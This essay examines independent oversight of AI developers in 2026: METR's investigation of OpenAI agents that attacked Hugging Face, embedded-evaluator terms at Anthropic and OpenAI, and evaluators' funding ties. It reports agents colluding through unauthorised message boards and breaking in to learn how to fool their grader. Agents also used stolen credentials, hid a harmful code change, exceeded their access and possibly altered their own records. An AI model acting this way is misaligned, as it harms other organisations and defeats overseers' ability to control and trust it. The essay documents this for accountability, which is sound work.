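On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published its view of what such an investigation needs. It said outside researchers should be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce their behaviour, see complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier signs of trouble. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

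METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the review in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, visited OpenAI's offices from the evening of 29 July to 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, for a total of six days. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

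For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, so they probably over-represented the agents most involved in it. After METR pointed out the gaps in its second draft, OpenAI used a broader search and provided almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The extra visits led the investigators to revise their report substantially. Until the third visit, for example, they thought a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of an important agent.

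METR also checked whether the evidence was complete. It took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent one another and looked for each sender's transcript. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is useful when the commissioner supplies the evidence, though OpenAI had provided both the messages and the transcripts. Hugging Face's account of when the attack ended offered some outside confirmation.

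### The period and the questions

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It chose the first date because an agent first gained administrator access to an important internal system that day, and the second because it was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR's own evidence supported the end date for the attacks on Hugging Face. But the unauthorised message boards dated back to May, before the agreed period, and agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after it, until at least 19 July.

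The agreement's seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. METR had proposed versions of the first six in its July article, and OpenAI added the last.

OpenAI's question was fair, and the answer was informative. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs that agents had to break into were impossible to attack in the permitted way, which gave the agents assigned to them a strong incentive to look for ways to cheat. But METR had also wanted to ask how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The agreement left out both questions, so readers did not learn how OpenAI's training had encouraged the agents to misbehave.

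The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. These were the topics on which findings could have reflected badly on the company rather than its models. OpenAI drew on METR's work in writing its separate report, but METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims. Because the two reports appeared together, readers could easily have assumed that one confirmed the other.

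METR could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that METR could only read what the agents had done and could not test whether they would do it again under different circumstances.

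### An OpenAI model reads the evidence

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens each (a token is a short word or part of one). If they averaged three million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about a century to get through the 1,300 or so that METR collected. More time on site would have let the investigators read more of the important passages themselves, but they would still have needed software to find them.

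METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it had evaluated in June, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR's agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and METR had to accept much that it could not check. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

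The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to private Hugging Face code under an innocent-looking description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second agent review the case, and it suggested that the first analysis might have been too harsh because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out.

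A model from another developer might not have shared these biases, but using one would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor or running a weaker open model on OpenAI's own machines. Either might have been possible with more preparation.

METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use for this analysis, more than two-fifths of the total cost of the Morse review. This is a weaker temptation than a fee because the money did not go to METR's staff, but it was the investigation's largest visible expense, and OpenAI controlled it. OpenAI also limited how fast the investigators could use the models, and raised that limit tenfold between the first and third visits at their request. A less cooperative developer could have slowed the work severely without refusing anything outright.

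### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the investigation in general. This was an improvement on the contracts published the previous November, which made the terms confidential. OpenAI could still redact any other non-public information.

METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording for each redaction so that readers would know where one had occurred. METR also stated on the first page that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let METR describe the gap, METR could have used this statement to warn readers that something was missing, even if it could not tell them what. This approach was a clear improvement on the footnote about gpt-oss.

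Some redactions were substantial. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR included labeled paraphrases of some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. Readers had to trust METR's judgment that none of these changes undermined its conclusions.

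OpenAI commented on more than confidential details, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Reviewers commonly correct a draft after the organisation under review has read it, and some of these changes probably improved the report. But METR could not say in August, as it had in June, that OpenAI's review had not affected the tone of its report.

METR wrote in a footnote that it needed good relations with the companies and also did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. It said this had affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

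This conflict of interest is more complicated than a fee. METR believed the public would be worse off if companies stopped asking for investigations, so it had a public-spirited reason to be careful with a company that had asked for one. Its donors could not remove that pressure, because only OpenAI can grant access to its unreleased models and internal records. METR disclosed this concern, which was honest and unusual, but readers still cannot tell which sentences the concern softened.

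### At OpenAI's discretion

The strongest criticism came from people who mostly admired the investigators, including Arnold and Llerena. They wrote that the only people known to have examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", according to Common Dreams. They wanted a federal body that had the power to demand documents and testimony and could work with outside experts such as METR. It would be modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States.

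The board also relies on engineers from the aircraft's manufacturer, who usually help it establish the facts because they know the machine best. But the board decides what to investigate and for how long, and it writes the conclusions without them. Airlines have to preserve the evidence. On 6 July, a day before it restarted the tests that led to the attack, OpenAI replaced an internal system that its agents had misused, which erased the messages they had left there. OpenAI had begun its own security investigation on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use of the system caused an outage. METR saw only one transcript from before that date.

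The findings embarrassed OpenAI, so defenders of the arrangement can argue first that the company probably did not have complete control of the message. METR reported that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also corrected the accepted explanation, finding that the agents already knew how to produce the answers to their tasks and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the system that would mark them. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) called the findings shocking. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover by AI.

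These findings are good evidence that METR was candid about what it examined, but they provide no evidence about what the agreement excluded. A company may more readily accept a frightening account of its models' behavior than an account of failures by its managers and security staff.

METR had also disclosed the limits of its review at length, and most of what critics know about them comes from its own report. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale inquiry included no comparable disclosure. Disclosure lets careful readers give a report less weight, but most people probably saw the findings in headlines that described the investigation as independent without qualification.

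The last defence is that OpenAI did not have to allow an outside review. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* makes this point, though it treats the findings as alarming (its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic). METR thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent, and within three weeks Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI deserves credit for going further than the law required. But because the review was voluntary, METR had to either accept OpenAI's dates, questions and redactions or refuse and publish nothing.

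The gap matters most for the days after 13 July, when, by OpenAI's account, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. METR's investigators said they could not rule out that agents had succeeded in altering their own records during that time. Platformer called OpenAI's discussion of the episode minimal.

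## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. His first proposed step was to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do so too and give the evaluators "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works in the developer's offices and systems for weeks or months.

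The case for embedding evaluators rests on how early problems can start. Evaluators had usually tested the final checkpoint, the version a developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that no such test could have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before customers see it. The danger also depends on the monitors and procedures around the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had something to gain from the argument, but the Hugging Face case does support the argument.

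On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make the arrangement credible. They wanted evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the company, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. They also wanted each company to embed several organisations with different expertise. The evaluators should control their own text, speak directly to the board, and publish after a time-limited redaction process that covers only matters such as trade secrets, privacy and security. They should be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report. Their access should match that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and include one-to-one conversations with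 staff.

The signatories included Jacob Steinhardt, chief executive of the non-profit evaluator Transluce, and a member of METR's policy staff, both in a personal capacity. Within two months, both organisations had to decide how much less than that list they would accept. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had already warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in real decisions.

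### Bargaining over what evaluators could publish

By mid-October the companies and evaluators were negotiating terms. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. According to its follow-up story, which NDTV ran as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the dispute was hard to settle because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. For example, the way a developer rewards its model during training is a trade secret, but it is also one of the first things to check if the model has learned to cheat.

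On 14 October, during the talks, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and let evaluators publish promptly and disclose any redactions or limits on access.

That month METR also published a proposal for alignment assessments, which examine whether a model acts against its developer's intentions. The method was meant to find the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR wrote that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

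Training code lets evaluators test what causes a model's behaviour. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model may discover that it cheats, but one with the training code and enough computing power could retrain a copy without the suspected reward and see whether the cheating stops. In August, OpenAI's terms had kept METR from asking how the Hugging Face agents' behaviour arose in training.

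### Anthropic's three tiers

A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in them. On 15 October the company announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company laptops, office space, and access to internal tools and systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic employees could share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, material covered by lawyer–client confidentiality, and details of model architecture.

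METR will write and publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in "narrow" categories defined in advance. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Including incidents and practices is important because OpenAI's summer agreement excluded the quality of that company's own investigation and repairs.

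METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of three. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval and publicly dispute redactions. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

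News reports describe the narrow categories differently. Infobae and Reuters' longer story list customer data, legally privileged material and architecture as things METR may not see. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a shorter Reuters story, gives much the same list as examples of what Anthropic may redact. So does UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Both versions could be true, but a right to redact only what METR had never seen would have little point. Anthropic also described information about computing and training as commercially sensitive, and a category covering those subjects would include much of what METR is there to study.

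Not all of Anthropic's evaluators meet the company's own criteria. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions, but SecureBio does not have that freedom. Accenture's independence is questionable because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to its business customers. Anthropic's test of independence is whether an evaluator holds equity in the company or depends on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to pass that test, but it would have difficulty meeting the stricter one in the September letter, which rules out other significant commercial business.

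Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of examined process behind them, while six people facing an employee's volume of documents would spend most of their time keeping up. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

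Krell is right about the volume, but METR can choose where to look. Six people who can follow a question from one document to the next may learn more than a larger team working from a fixed set of files. The bigger weakness in the comparison with banks is that a bank does not pick or invite its examiners and cannot ask them to leave.

### The evidence missing from METR's November report

On 5 November METR published a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had analysed internal data and interviewed employees for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also estimated that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, and that much of the acceleration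 came from AI. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's staff disagreed about some of this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it had described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

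Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, but it is also a safety reason for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. Readers can't tell from the published text which reason was behind the redactions. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It is hard to guess how that would affect the editing, because the doubling could excite investors and also frighten regulators.

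Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said work on the report had begun well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them. It was done under earlier terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much wider power than the one it announced in October. If the new redaction categories cover only customers, lawyers and architecture, METR's next report would probably include much of the evidence missing from this one, but if they include anything that might help a competitor, it could have much the same gaps.

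McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. But an analysis by the company that removed the evidence is not an independent check on METR's. For now, outsiders who accept the estimate are relying on METR's reputation.

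### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and other developers had signed at the White House in September. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

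The longest of the four engagements belongs to Apollo. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They are looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. They will test four claims:

- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not provoke it;
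- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo had recommended this approach in September, because a definite claim can turn out to be false. The drawback is that evaluators only have to check what the company claims. For example, if nobody at OpenAI claims that managers act promptly on warnings, evaluators don't have to check whether they do.

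UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see code, datasets, training-run results with the available reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models that Apollo can question. Access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or damaging to its intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

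The smaller agreement with Transluce has clearer published terms. From early December, its staff have six weeks to examine the tests that OpenAI runs to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the system that scores it. They get access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts of earlier runs, and written arguments that the models are safe. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that this access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Transluce can ask for more and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

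Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but it could also keep out a known critic. Thomas Berger refused to serve on the Sardar Sarovar review unless he could pick his own team.

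METR's work at OpenAI was less settled. OpenAI wrote that it intended to conduct two assessments with METR, one of them on OpenAI's monitoring. In the other, METR would look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model learns by trial and reward. METR would set its own priorities within that run, and could sample versions of the model and read transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October.

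Even so, the new assessment would fix one weakness of METR's June evaluation, which could draw only on incidents that OpenAI had noticed. It includes failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Apollo's first claim also covers whether training encourages models to misbehave, which the August agreement left out.

Goodfire's role differs from the other evaluators'. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will use Goodfire's own software to monitor training runs and fix undesired behaviour. Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal may show that Goodfire values its independence,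 but it could still sell itself to OpenAI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

### Talking to employees

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR story, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation.

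Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the software watching for misbehaving models failed for a weekend. If the engineer is not on the approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing the failure properly with the engineer, and a manager may then learn the engineer's name. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo still cannot publish the remark by itself. It can look for the gap in the monitoring records, if they fall within the agreed period, or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

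The attestation rule has some merit. Employees can be mistaken or may know only part of a story, and if a company formally confirms something false, others can later hold that against it. The rule works worst for facts that leave few records, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning, and a company also has the most reason not to confirm those facts.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because staff tell evaluators what they are missing. She also objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Those messages are useful because employees did not write them for evaluators, just as World Bank staff did not write their internal documents for the Morse panel.

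OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can use an existing process to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. This makes the rules less strict, but OpenAI still makes the decisions.

Employees may also have been wary of talking to evaluators. By the time of the November agreements, OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators, and OpenAI denied the connection. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. A company may have good reasons for a dismissal that it cannot publish, but neither outsiders nor an employee deciding whether to mention a fault to Apollo can tell who is right.

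The September letter would not have solved this problem. Its signatories asked for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, but the staff who help them may have the most to lose. Anthropic's rule that employees can treat METR like a colleague is better on this point, because an ordinary conversation does not draw attention to the employee. The rule's value will depend on what happens to the first employee who tells METR something embarrassing.

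### Both companies on the same points

The six controls that a commissioner can hold over a review give a common way to compare the two sets of terms.

| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies laptops, offices and internal tools | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, devices and workspace |
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and Accenture | OpenAI chose Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
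| Staff who do the work | Six from METR | Six from Apollo; OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team |
| Timing | METR's access began by 15 October | Apollo has four months; Transluce has six weeks from early December |
| Access to evidence | METR: close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or architecture. SecureBio: one chapter of a risk report | Apollo: agreed claims, models, periods and employees. Transluce: a handful of models and selected tests. METR: one large training run |
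| Publication | METR: no veto, and redactions that METR may dispute in public. SecureBio: needs approval | Apollo: redactions, and attestation for what employees say. Transluce: redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |

Money separates the companies least, since METR refuses payment from both.

Time is no longer the main limit either. Six Apollo staff will put in roughly 500 person-days over four months if they all work full time. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI in the summer, a total of 18 person-days. But more time will not help Apollo with matters outside the agreed claims.

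OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the number of evaluators. It signed with four at once, and three of them are studying related questions about alignment, so one may catch what another misses. At Anthropic, only METR has deep access, so no other evaluator with that access can correct its blind spots. The September letter also asked for coverage across different areas of risk. Anthropic has a biosecurity evaluator, while OpenAI's first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards.

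Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for dictating different terms, times and levels of access to each of the four evaluators. (Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) Dividing the work by speciality is sensible, but it means only OpenAI sees all of it. A rule letting the four share information with each other would answer most of this objection.

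Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly in what they let evaluators publish. Transluce cannot publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models, a stricter rule than any Anthropic imposes on METR. If METR had worked under Transluce's terms in August, it could not have published its findings on the main model in the Hugging Face attack, a model OpenAI did not plan to release. The public would have learned only what OpenAI chose to disclose about those agents. The rule also weakens the main argument for embedding evaluators, which is that dangerous behaviour can appear long before release.

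Transluce's unredacted findings will still reach the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The evaluators can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and can raise concerns directly with the committee. This arrangement nearly meets the letter's demand for unfiltered communication with boards, and the condition under which Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports. The committee's own independence remains a problem, given how much the foundation's board overlaps with the board of the company Transluce is examining.

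OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce said so in its announcement, and none of the evaluators who accepted the terms claims otherwise. Apollo wrote in September that meaningful external testing requires employee-equivalent access, and seven weeks later it called a much narrower pilot an ambitious first step. The two statements look inconsistent, but an evaluator that holds out for full access may get none, and the developer can turn to someone less demanding. Critics learned about the limits of both agreements because Transluce and Apollo published them.

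Korbak wrote that embedded auditing can achieve its purpose only when outsiders have the same access as staff, which someone hired for one particular task does not have. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak had just lost his job at OpenAI, but he had also handled evaluators' requests there and would have known what they usually lacked.

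OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, wrote that the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI is right about standards only in the sense that the industry has not agreed on any, since the September letter had set out detailed conditions two months earlier. Its expectation of deeper relationships has better support, because Transluce has an understanding with OpenAI for a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

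Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had brought in credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but insisted that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. He hoped the pilots would be a step toward meeting it.

So far the comparison is mostly of what the companies have promised. Transluce's six-week placement runs into January 2027, and Apollo's four-month placement will take longer. In practice, a company could redact more heavily or approve more requests than its terms suggest.

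Experts told Reuters that they doubted the evaluators' independence because both companies choose who examines them. Neither company was legally required to admit evaluators, although OpenAI acted under heavy pressure, and each can presumably let its arrangements lapse. DeepMind's review panel also had good terms, until Google took over the unit and saw no need for the panel.

Competition may make the arrangement fragile. METR's report led to a week of headlines about how fast Anthropic was accelerating, and a developer that keeps evaluators out avoids such headlines. Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined the public calls for embedded evaluators in September, and Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House Accord. But calling for evaluators or signing the Accord doesn't settle what an evaluator may see, whom it may question,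 or what it may publish.

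## The evaluators' own money and their AEF-1 standard

METR and Transluce take no fees from the developers they examine, and METR relies mostly on donors to pay its staff. In late November, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the donors behind such groups are too close to the AI industry for the public to trust the evaluators as independent. He was criticising the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wrote the September letter on embedded evaluators and, before that, AEF-1, the voluntary standard for independent evaluations.

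### Who pays

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a programme housed at the conference organiser TED that pools money from several philanthropists. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the programme raised about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to work together on tests for dangerous AI capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. METR now also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and several pooled funds as supporters. It receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR credited "generous support from donors" for a round of hiring.

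METR does not accept gifts made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. This is stricter than its earlier rule. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated forum post, METR's founder wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current rule, as worded, does not mention former employees, who may still own shares.

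METR names its donors but not how much each one gives, so a reader can't tell whether its largest donor supplies 5% of the budget or 50%. Epoch AI, a research non-profit that builds AI benchmarks, discloses more. Its *Support us* page gives the date and size of every donation of $70,000 or more. The donations listed from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, total more than $34 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Losing that donor would hurt Epoch whatever the donor's intentions, so the accountants' worry about firms that rely on one large client applies to donors too.

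Having many donors helps, as it did for the World Commission on Dams, but only if the donors would not all withdraw for the same reason. Bak-Coleman thinks the evaluators are weakest here. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has spent heavily on reducing the risks of AI.

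METR's own list gives Bak-Coleman's account some support. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, was among the investors in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, led that round and is the main source of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends for groups such as METR. These facts don't show what either man owns now, or that either has tried to influence a report. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and replies that his complaint is about the structure, not anyone's intentions.

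Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a foundation called, say, "Carboniferous Giving" paid the inspectors. The comparison captures how the funding looks but exaggerates the link. The evaluators' funder is an early investor's foundation rather than the company's, and a minority shareholder has much less to lose from a bad safety report than the company does. Bak-Coleman also cites the Cochrane review of drug trials, but in those trials companies directly funded tests of their own products. Nobody has measured how much bias remains when the money passes from an investor through a foundation to an evaluator.

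It is also unclear which findings a donor would prefer. Someone with Anthropic shares might prefer a lenient report on Anthropic, or an alarming one on OpenAI. Many donors give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may be more willing to renew a grant after an alarming finding than after a dull one. METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack were bad for OpenAI, which counts against the idea that industry money makes evaluators timid, but they do not rule out a bias towards alarm.

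Commercial evaluators have customers and investors, whereas METR has donors. The chief executive of Vals AI, a company that tests models against benchmarks, signed the Forum's September letter. The letter's condition on other significant business could force a company like his to choose between having a developer as a customer and evaluating that developer. Investors raise a separate problem. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors.

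### People who move between developers and evaluators

Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. He then directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, was METR's chief operating officer and sits on its board. He was also a founding adviser to Transluce. According to NPR, Conrad Stosz is both Transluce's head of governance and the Forum's chair.

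Bak-Coleman mapped dozens of such ties. He used AI extensively to make the map and asked readers to report mistakes, so the individual ties he cites sources for are more reliable than the map's overall picture.

People who have worked inside a developer know where to look, so banning evaluators from hiring them would make it harder to notice what a company has left out. But if the several organisations that a company embeds share donors, advisers and ideas about which risks matter, they are more likely to miss the same things, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, is one of the few members that Bak-Coleman treats as outside this circle.

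### The clauses of AEF-1

The Forum released the standard at a public launch in San Diego that Transluce presented. The current text, version 1, dates from 4 December 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Stosz, Charles Foster and Michael Chen of METR, and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among the standard's first seven authors. Evaluators therefore helped write the standard they now use to vouch for themselves. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. Evaluators can fill in the standard's checklist and publish it with their reports.

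Section 2.2 requires the system provider (the developer whose model is under test) to have had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The September letter sets more specific conditions on ownership and pay.

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, which the checklist breaks down into specific questions. One is about equity and would reveal a competitor's stake in the evaluator. Another, 2.4(5), is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

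*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the other conditions, which concern the work itself. At a minimum, the evaluator must be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally it can also examine the model's internal workings. It needs enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must also decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

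That last condition is narrower than a right to publish. An evaluator might write the whole report and still need the developer's permission to release it, or lose much of the evidence to redactions. The September letter includes limits on redaction, so the Forum was asking for more on publication in 2026 than its 2025 standard seems to guarantee.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

People involved in the Forum responded to the first post by referring Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it, was not persuaded, and on 3 December called the standard "Swiss cheese" in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

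Some of his complaints are about style. He contrasts AEF-1's 19 pages with the single page on conflicts of interest from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and notes that about a third of AEF-1's 39 references are to the authors' own work. The comparison of length is unfair, since AEF-1 also covers access, computing, time and methods. His point that the standard leaves out decades of writing on conflicts of interest is more serious, because medicine has already solved several of the problems he goes on to list.

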